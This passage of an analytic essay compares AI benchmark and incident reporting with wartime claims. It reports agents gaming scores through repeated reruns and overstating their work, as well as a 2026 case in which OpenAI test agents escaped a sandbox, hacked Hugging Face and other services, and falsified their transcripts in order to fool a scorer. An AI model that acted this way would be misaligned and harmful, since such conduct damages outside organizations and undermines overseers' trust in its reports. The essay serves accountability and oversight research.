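Epoch was not a fully independent judge, because OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath. The public learned this only when OpenAI announced its record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Fortune (2025) described the affair as a bit of a benchmarking scandal. Epoch admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract had required OpenAI's permission before it could disclose the company's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch also did not explain at first what the contract said about access to the problems and who owned them.

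Epoch's finding of 10 percent deserves more credit than a flattering one would because it embarrassed a client. The contract also raised the possibility that OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the problems, which the rerun could not rule out because such training would have inflated Epoch's score too. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's report was accurate, but said in January 2025 that Epoch could not vouch for it without testing the model on a holdout set of problems withheld from OpenAI.

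FrontierMath is no longer difficult for the best models. Our World in Data describes it as having 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

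A developer that exaggerates a benchmark score may find a year later that its newer models have passed that score, whereas a gunner's mistaken claim to have shot down a fighter over Lille never became true. An exaggerated score therefore does its harm mostly in the first months, when customers and investors are choosing between models. Epoch's correction took about four months, which is very quick by the standards of military history but slow for a product launch.

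### One hundred thousand scores

A single case can't show how developers usually behave. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) had gathered 101,955 published results from 30 organizations by June 2026, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They collected the results from leaderboards, the output of common testing programs, and contributions from other researchers. For each result, they recorded who had reported it and whether the report gave the settings needed to repeat the test. They also compared scores where several organizations had reported on the same model and benchmark.

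For 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second account to compare it with. That party was often an outsider rather than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had results only from outsiders, and six had results only from the developer. Developer-only reporting was most common for tests of AI agents, at 15.1 percent, and rare for safety tests, at 0.8 percent.

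Repeating the tests would be difficult too. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5 percent of results, and both the plan and the limits were missing for every agent test.

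Only 180 pairs, about 0.4 percent of the total, allowed a comparison between a developer's report and an outsider's. In these, the developers had filled in 0.0 percent of the basic fields and the outsiders 16.6 percent, so even the outsiders left out about five settings in every six. Some of the difference may come from how the results reached the database, since testing programs that outsiders use can record settings automatically, while a launch announcement usually gives only the score.

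The same project's guide for reporters, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, sensibly describes a published score as a claim, and warns that a blank means nobody reported a result, not that the model scored zero. It also describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That goes too far, because a blank alone doesn't show whether the developer hid a setting or never thought to report it. It helps here to ask about good faith and accuracy separately, as Langlois and Seignobos do.

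### Why disagreement does not prove inflation

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which two or more organizations had reported scores for the same model on the same measure. In 94 of them, or 51.9 percent, the scores differed by more than 5 percent. They also report a disagreement rate of 7.2 percent across all model-benchmark pairs with several reporters. This rate is probably lower because most of those pairs had no two scores on the same measure. The 51.9 percent figure is more useful for judging how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small part of the database.

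Both figures count any disagreement between scores, whichever is higher and whoever reported it, so neither shows that developers inflate their scores. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, the database lists 20.9 percent from Hugging Face and 61.8 percent from Arcadia Impact, neither of which developed the model. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may have tested different ones. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent, and the highest comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

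Some of the disagreements may not be real, because the threshold doesn't account for chance variation between runs. The software that matched different names for the same benchmark was also right only 77.4 percent of the time in a sample, so it may have treated two different tests as one. Historians make the same mistake when they match a claimed sinking to the wrong ship.

An independent test can even be unfair to the developer. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on an ARC benchmark in which a model has to act over many steps. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too, so the official score was a correct measurement of the model working without them. When testers let the model keep its reasoning and gave it a condensed record of earlier steps, its score on the public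 tasks rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

To show that developers' reported scores are inflated, researchers would have to rerun a large sample of the tests with the same models and settings, and find that the original scores were too high much more often than too low. The Evaluation Cards database can't support that comparison yet, because the settings are often missing.

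Some of its results are reassuring. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had scores from at least two organizations, and only six of them had scores that disagreed by more than the threshold. Just 12 models had scores from both the developer and an outsider. Even if all six disagreements were among these 12, outsiders broadly confirmed the developer's score for the other six. Six is a very small number, and MMLU-Pro may be unusually easy to repeat because it is a standard question-and-answer test. But confirmations attract less attention than disputes, so a reader who follows only the news will probably think that reruns contradict developers more often than they do.

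### AI agents' reports on their own work

In AI development, the first account of a piece of work is now often a summary written by the AI agent that did it, much as a battle claim started with an airman. Tests in 2026 found that these summaries overstate the work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes an experiment that Epoch AI published that October. Epoch asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new way to train AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen.

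Both models did poorly, and both wrote reports suggesting that they had succeeded. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which is the same trick as testing ten equal versions and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its reruns in its log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). In its report, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol left them out of its report. Both models also described their methods at length as if they were new, though the methods did little and drew on existing work that the models barely acknowledged.

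On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the improvement that the human method produced. But its method slowed training. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Two newer models, whose training data had probably included the human researchers' paper, came closer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based partly on the published one. It did not mention the published method in its report, although it had searched the starting code for that method's name.

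Epoch thinks the reruns were probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Historians have the same difficulty with a gunner's claim, but they have no log of his thinking. The models' logs show that both had recognized that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. But one experiment on one research problem can't show how often this happens.

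Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a simpler kind of overclaim on a larger scale. Tosato had twelve models review sets of files, some of which contained planted defects, and compared each agent's final report with its transcript. An agent overclaimed if it reported reading a file it had never opened, regardless of its intentions or the quality of its review.

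The agents failed to read every file in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, so about 55 percent of all runs produced a misleading report. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59 percent for the best model to 96 percent for the worst. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

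Research papers written by AI have similar problems. Scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories examined 135 of them and found integrity defects in 114, or 84 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. None of the 135 met all of the scientists' criteria.

None of this shows that developers publish inflated scores, since the agents wrote these reports for outside researchers, who caught the errors. But a developer whose staff use agents to run tests and summarize results is in the position of the intelligence officer at Lille, and will need to ask better questions than he did. The developer also has the advantage of a transcript. It can use Tosato's method and check the agent's report against that transcript the same day, much as historians later checked Fuchida's story against *Akagi*'s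 landing times.

### What a rerun needs

To rerun a test, outsiders need the model, the tasks and the setup, and they often lack at least one. OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that it demonstrated in December 2024. Buntz reports that a US export-control directive made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable to the public in June 2026, so most outsiders could not have checked its scores even if Anthropic had published every setting. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an outsider who starts late may be testing a different model with a similar name.

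Secrecy about the tasks is a harder problem because it serves a good purpose. Epoch kept 290 of the 300 problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers private so that they would not end up in training data. As a result, hardly anyone except Epoch could repeat the test, and the public had to trust an institute that OpenAI had paid. Anyone can rerun an open benchmark, but its answers may be in any model's training data.

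First Proof avoids this dilemma by using new problems each time. In October 2026 it gave each system 24 hours and allowed no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and took off marks for wrong answers so that a blank scored better than a wrong answer. First Proof then published the problems, solutions, code, referees' reports, costs and logs, so outsiders can check the whole record. It doesn't matter if the old problems end up in training data, because the organizers plan another batch for January 2027. However, the test is very small, with only ten problems, and it takes many mathematicians to grade.

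Rerunning a test can be expensive even when everything needed for it is available. Epoch's experiment with the two research agents cost thousands of dollars in computing. Commercial testers and research institutes can afford that for a few prominent models, but not for 5,816.

A score from a test that nobody can rerun is much like a battle claim. It may be harder to check, because historians could sometimes compare a battle claim with the enemy's loss records decades later, whereas a company can withdraw a model and leave outsiders with nothing to test. But when the model, the tasks and the setup are all available, a rerun is better evidence than historians of air combat ever had.

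### Reporting standards

If missing settings are the main obstacle, the obvious remedy is to make developers state them. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to write a reporting standard, STREAM. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, on which a developer may prefer a low score. Developers who follow it report the exact version of the model, the number of test questions and runs, the grading method, the uncertainty in the result, and the techniques testers used to get the model's best performance. They also report what result would have changed the company's conclusion and whether anyone involved disagreed with that conclusion. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the report.

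Asking several of these questions about o3's mathematics score would have prevented much of the confusion over it. The exact model version, the number of runs and the testing methods would have explained most of the gap between 25 percent and 10 percent. Asking them would also reveal changes to a familiar test. For its o3 report, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a biology benchmark called ProtocolQA with open-ended ones. It had good reason to make the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who missed the change might compare the new score with old ones.

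The Eighth Air Force's stricter definitions required details that gunners often couldn't see. Developers, by contrast, know which model they tested and how many times, so they can fill in a form that requires this information. The form won't improve the test itself, though. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, and that even a very detailed report may not allow a rerun if the test used a private model, harness or set of questions.

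Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a shorter form that any developer could attach to a model in *EvalCards*, which is separate from Evaluation Cards. They tried it on existing models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model. That model's card lists 11 benchmark scores but has no metric for six of them, and it has no safety results. Their most useful idea is a procedure for challenging a published claim, in which a named team has to reply by published deadlines. An outsider whose rerun disagreed with the developer's result could use this procedure to challenge it.

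All these forms are weakest on the choices that come before the published test. STREAM's summary checklist has no question about how many other benchmarks the developer ran and left out, or how many versions of the model it tried. A company could answer every question truthfully and still publish only the best of ten results. The usual remedy in medicine and the social sciences is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see any results. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan. So far that field is empty for all 635 benchmarks, though the database is new and few developers have had much chance to fill it in.

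## How developers report incidents: OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders can't rerun an accident the way they can sometimes rerun a benchmark test, so they depend on written accounts, as historians do for a battle. Often the only account comes from the company whose model caused the accident. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an exception, because the victim, the company responsible and two outside research groups all published accounts within six weeks.

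Nobody disputes the main events. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. Agents escaped the sandbox, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face. The accounts differ over who noticed, what the agents were trying to do, and what OpenAI could have known beforehand.

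### Six weeks of accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared first, on 16 July. It said that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend, and that the company had logged more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data and did not know which model had driven the attack.

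Hugging Face did not know whose agents it had been fighting when it wrote its account, so it could not slant the account for or against OpenAI. But it had its own interests. A hacked company wants to look vigilant, and Hugging Face, which hosts freely available models, made a point of reporting that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack and that a freely available one had done it. Its list of repairs included improving its alerts so that a serious signal would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been poor.

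Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own, in a post headlined as a partnership between the two companies to address a security incident. Fatimah's news report the next day had a blunter headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). OpenAI described its findings as preliminary. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable pre-release model" had been so intent on solving ExploitGym that they went to Hugging Face for the solutions, and that its own security team had discovered the activity.

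On 28 July OpenAI added seven points, including that the pre-release model was actually a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, took this to mean that the incident had affected more organizations than OpenAI first reported (*OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). At about the same time Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which is not fully independent because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026).

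OpenAI staff also disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August that agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since May, and that the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems had continued after the Hugging Face break-in ended.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

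| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 and 28 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR and Redwood, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected it | Hugging Face, earlier that week | OpenAI "internally", and Hugging Face on its own systems | Hugging Face first; OpenAI had an alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | Did not investigate |
| Number of agents | A "swarm", number unknown | Not given | No total | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
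| Motive | Not known | To get test solutions | To get test solutions; the companion post adds an interest in the scoring | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
| Earlier warnings | None | None mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Mentions the July outage and investigation |
| Outside damage | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Hugging Face, then four accounts elsewhere | 41 Hugging Face production workers, four private code repositories and another company's customer | Left this to the two companies |

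### Who noticed, and when

The August report shows that OpenAI did not catch its models attacking Hugging Face. A reader would naturally have concluded that it did, because OpenAI's sentence about discovering the activity internally came straight after a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, but over activity on OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it to the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company had not known about the breach until a week after it happened.

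The connection came on 20 July from a comparison of separate records, similar to those Alden made in his work on submarine claims. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Each company had collected its evidence without knowing about the other's, so the match is the best corroboration in the affair.

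Hugging Face's part in stopping the attack looks a little smaller than it did at first. OpenAI's first post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. But METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and it doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

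The August report also revealed the earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had taken down a shared service by overloading it, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.

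OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. Responders had identified a message board only eight days earlier. Battle claims often lost their qualifiers before they reached headquarters, but here an investigation's main finding seems not to have reached the leaders at all.

OpenAI's list of dated events sometimes makes the company look worse than its narrative does. In the narrative, OpenAI says it stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert" of 19 July. The list puts the alert at 12:03 and the first steps to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, such as access keys. Investigating may well have taken most of those five and a half hours, but someone who read only the narrative would not guess that it took so long.

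### What the agents were after

In ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the right answers without exploiting that flaw. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they got this way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

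METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 percent were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most were interested in both, since 97 showed at least some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's first explanation therefore had some basis, but it gave what was probably the lesser motive as the only one.

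OpenAI's documents of 26 August differ slightly on this point. The technical report still describes agents looking for solutions online. The companion post says the same, but adds that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer, because of what they believed about the scorer. That belief was mistaken. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer, so they could have passed at any time with the answers they had.

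METR and OpenAI also have a smaller disagreement, over how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. METR says two and OpenAI says 14. Neither explains the difference, and OpenAI's own figure makes the company look worse.

### Which way the corrections went

If the errors in a company's first account come only from haste, some corrections should make the company look worse and others should make it look better. Eight facts that emerged later either corrected OpenAI's post of 21 July or filled an important gap in it.

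| Subject | What emerged later | Effect on OpenAI | Did OpenAI have the information on 21 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's alert came after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned other activity | Hurt | Yes |
| Earlier warnings | Staff saw signs in May, June and early July | Hurt | In its records |
| OpenAI's own systems | Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July | Hurt | Yes, at least in outline |
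| Other services | Agents got into four accounts and took over a customer's application | Hurt | In part |
| Motive | Mainly to fool the scorer | Hurt | Probably not |
| Number of agents | About 700 took part | Hurt | Probably not |
| Main model | A prototype the company never meant to release | Helped | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Made up only about 5 percent of the agents | Helped | Probably not |

Six of the eight corrections hurt OpenAI and two helped it. If each correction were equally likely to go either way, at least six of eight would hurt the company about one time in seven, so the imbalance could be due to chance. The count also depends on how one divides up the facts, and would change if someone treated the two points about models as one or split the warnings into three. It leaves out claims about other circumstances, such as OpenAI's preliminary finding that its usual safeguards can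 cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

A larger problem is that reported damage tends to grow over time, whoever writes the report. Hugging Face's account changed in the same direction as OpenAI's. It first mentioned several credentials, but the August report lists credentials for databases, messaging, source code and cloud services, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. Investigators begin with the damage they have confirmed and then find more. First counts of one's own damage therefore tend to be low, just as first counts of the enemy's losses tend to be high, even when the people counting are honest.

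It is fairer to judge the post only by facts OpenAI already had. On 21 July its staff knew when their alert had come, and the June alert was in the company's records, although whoever wrote the post may not have known about it. The post left out both of these unfavourable facts. It disclosed that the agents had widened their access inside OpenAI's research environment, but only as a step towards reaching the internet, and it did not mention the administrator control they gained on 19 July. But OpenAI also knew that its main model was a research prototype, and calling it "pre-release" wrongly suggested that a product on its way to customers was dangerous. A company carefully managing the story would probably not have made that mistake.

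That argument has a weakness too, because an alarming incident can advertise a model. The first post called the break-in unprecedented, described the models' abilities as state of the art, and encouraged defenders to apply for access to them. News that an "even more capable" model was on the way might have worried some customers and attracted others.

The sentence about internal discovery is still the hardest to excuse. It was literally true but gave a false impression, which OpenAI could have corrected in a few words by adding a date it already had.

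### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI can fairly reply that it labelled the post preliminary and promised a full report. It published one day after making the connection, when it could not have known how many agents had taken part or read enough of their reasoning to judge their motives. Readers who want early accounts have to accept errors in them. The RAF announced its figures for 15 September 1940 with much less warning that they might change.

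The most damaging facts also came from OpenAI itself. METR did not examine how the company had responded to the incident, so it could not have revealed that staff had advised against stopping the run on 27 June, and Hugging Face could not have known. Such an admission deserves extra credit, especially because outsiders could not easily have discovered it.

OpenAI deserves somewhat less credit for the admission because of its timing. It came five weeks after the first post, when OpenAI had already promised a technical report and, as Fortune wrote, was under heavy pressure to explain itself. Outside advisers had been working on the case since its early days. By then, leaving out the June alert would have been risky. Even so, OpenAI gave the alert's date, what the responders had found and what they advised, when it could have described the alert vaguely.

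OpenAI was less consistent in its wording. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", admitting a missed opportunity. In the companion post of the same day, it wrote that they "should have", admitting a fault.

### The commanders' excuses

OpenAI's August accounts contain traces of several devices that commanders use to explain failure, most clearly blaming subordinates. The technical report attributes the advice of 27 June to on-call staff and excuses their leaders, who had not understood what the message board meant. It doesn't identify who decided to restart the tests, stating only that cyber evaluation workloads "resumed on July 7". METR writes that OpenAI approved the restart. Caesar was also careful about whom he blamed for the failure at Gergovia. He did not blame his own arrangements, though, whereas OpenAI admitted weaknesses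 in how it passed warnings upwards and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run.

OpenAI also appeals to bad luck, calling the incident an outlier produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and unusually persistent models. Its own evidence makes this hard to accept. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Serious unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. And no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, so the test regularly included very hard or impossible tasks.

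OpenAI also writes that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, a claim that resembles Fuchida's five minutes at Midway. It may be right, since METR's examples show agents discussing their plans quite openly. But OpenAI had refined its monitoring with hindsight, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Responders investigated the alert of 27 June and let the run continue.

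METR could not question the research model mainly responsible for the incident, because OpenAI shut it away afterward. The evidence still supports blaming the model, since METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents involved to it. OpenAI also acknowledged its own part in the training, the weak controls and the slow response.

Unlike Montgomery, OpenAI did not change the goal afterwards. It wrote that the incident should never have occurred, and it did not pretend that it had meant to test whether its agents could escape.

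Control over the record is harder to assess. OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence and set the dates that METR could examine. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions it had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's. METR's report partly makes up for the omission by explaining that OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned them that other methods would fail.

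### When the log is unreliable too

Software writes an agent's transcript, but this incident shows that the agent can tamper with it. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agent had falsified part of at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent. The falsified parts show actions or results that did not occur.

The falsifications that METR found were small tests and easy to recognise once someone looked. METR saw no agent that had successfully rewritten its earlier history, but a skilful falsification would be harder to spot, so 96 is a minimum. METR noticed the falsified passages only in mid-August, on its third visit to OpenAI, when the company supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. If METR had published after its second visit, it would have treated the transcripts as sound.

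OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their records, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR describes false results in transcripts that OpenAI had provided. Both could be right if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but the two reports don't show whether they do. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

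The agents altered the record of what they did, but fortunately they left their reasoning about doing so in the same transcripts. METR isn't sure why they expected the scorer to ignore that reasoning. The transcripts resemble the secret recordings of captured German generals. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might be more careful.

Gaps in the record matter as well as false entries. Most of the transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had restarted and wiped recent work. To test how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. It traced 93 to the exact action and six more to an agent in its set. It estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board, a kind of estimate that few historians of air combat could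 make about their own evidence.

METR's three investigators had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule that out. If an army asked a regiment under investigation to summarise the war diaries, someone else would need to check the summary. METR did check samples by hand, and it published this limitation alongside its findings.

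### A breach nobody else had noticed

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's statement, gives the fullest timeline. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older tests because of the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

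The government was not quick either. Its staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency responsible told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the public learned of the breach from the government two days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays in Canberra. These delays gave ministers some reason to keep attention on the 84 days.

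The two sides also described the damage differently. OpenAI wrote that its model had reached summary health statistics and the names of internal files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that allegation when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the accounts on 24 September. Both sides agreed there was no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Because their interests are opposed, their agreement is stronger evidence than OpenAI's word alone.

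The 84-day figure is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did not know about the breach for roughly the first eight weeks. It then waited nearly four weeks before reporting it. OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had done so for Hugging Face in July, within a day. OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August do not mention the Medicare breach, although the company had found it by then. Those accounts were about Hugging Face, but readers would have wanted to know about the other case.

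The obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, whereas nobody outside the company seems to have noticed the incident in Australia. The difference in speed may also be partly due to how serious the incidents were, since an attack by hundreds of agents calls for a faster response than one agent reading statistics. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

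### The wider sample

OpenAI has published other cases of its agents misbehaving. Its technical report describes an agent that was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but got hold of the original and copied it. Another gave itself administrator rights to change the time shown on a post. Both earned a reward in training. In July OpenAI had also mentioned that agents got into a few accounts during other tests. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, because few people outside the company could have discovered them. But they don't show how many others OpenAI found and kept to itself, or how many it never found. A rival that had published none might have safer models, weaker monitoring or a more cautious legal department. Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer, but each company chooses which cases to publish, so comparing their counts is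 not a fair way to compare their models.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes incidents it has collected from several developers. It rated each by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and by what the agent did to avoid detection. The list grew out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information.

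METR took some of the incidents from public documents such as system cards, heard about others privately from companies, and found the rest when agents cheated in its own tests. The public reports are the most likely to reflect what a company wants people to know. Private reports embarrass the company less, so they may be franker, but the company still chooses what to report. The incidents METR found itself are the only ones that don't depend on a developer's willingness to report, but they show how agents behave in METR's tests rather than in the company's daily work.

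From all this evidence, METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Readers can use the list to see what kinds of incident happen but not to rank the companies, because a company that reported nothing, publicly or privately, would appear on it only if METR's own tests caught its models cheating.

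## Official historians and outside investigators: who controls access

METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in contradicted OpenAI about what the agents were after, so readers could reasonably treat it as a second account. But METR worked in OpenAI's offices, used documents OpenAI supplied, and covered the dates OpenAI chose. Armies have made similar arrangements with historians for more than a century, and those historians have not always been independent.

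The people under investigation can influence an outsider's account without writing any of it. They may appoint the investigator, decide which questions and dates to cover, select the documents, or delete passages from the finished text. After he became head of the navy, Admiral David Beatty, who had commanded the British battlecruisers at Jutland, pressed for changes to Captain Harper's official record of the battle. The people under investigation may also decide whether to give the investigator access again, which gives the investigator a reason to stay on good terms with them.

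### Edmonds and the comments on his drafts

Brigadier-General Sir James Edmonds directed the British official history of the First World War from 1919 until the late 1940s. He had served at army headquarters in France and been at staff college with Field Marshal Sir Douglas Haig, whose battles he had to describe. The government paid him and gave him files that most other historians could not read until the 1960s.

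Edmonds sent his drafts to officers who had fought in the battles, from generals down to battalion officers, and asked for corrections. He had good reason to do this, because if a battalion lost most of its officers in one morning, its war diary might contain only a few lines about the fighting, and letters from other survivors could supply what was missing. But the procedure also let generals protest at length against judgments of themselves that they thought unfair, an opportunity that the men who had died carrying out their orders did not have.

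Historians still disagree about how far this softened the history. Liddell Hart, who knew Edmonds well, recorded that Edmonds criticized Haig much more harshly in conversation than in print. Tim Travers, in *The Killing Ground* (1987), compared the drafts and letters with the published volumes and argued that Edmonds had protected Haig and his headquarters. Andrew Green read much of the same correspondence for *Writing the Great War* (2003) and found the volumes more accurate, and more critical, than their reputation suggests. G. C. Wynne, who had drafted much of the volume on Passchendaele, disagreed so strongly with Edmonds's revisions that he refused to have his name on the title page.

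Travers and Green may both be partly right. A volume can report orders, times and losses accurately enough for a careful reader to work out who blundered, without stating it outright. Officers studying for promotion might read it that carefully, but most of the public would not.

The comments also could not correct a mistake that none of the commenters knew about or minded. Edmonds added about 30 percent to the German casualty figures for the Somme, which made the battle look much less one-sided. He argued that German lists left out lightly wounded men whom British lists included. British officers had no way to check German hospital returns and little reason to complain about the result. M. J. Williams attacked the addition in the 1960s, and few historians now accept an increase that large.

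Australia gave its official historian, the former war correspondent Charles Bean, more freedom. The government promised that nobody would censor his volumes, and he criticized British generals more openly than Edmonds did. He still wasn't neutral, because he greatly admired the Australian soldiers he had lived among, but when he was too kind to someone, it was usually his own choice.

Historians can argue about Edmonds in such detail because his drafts and the replies survive in the British archives, where anyone can now compare them with the printed text.

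### Marshall and the men who did not fire

S. L. A. Marshall, a Detroit newspaperman who became a US Army combat historian, was largely free from interference, but hardly anyone could check his work.

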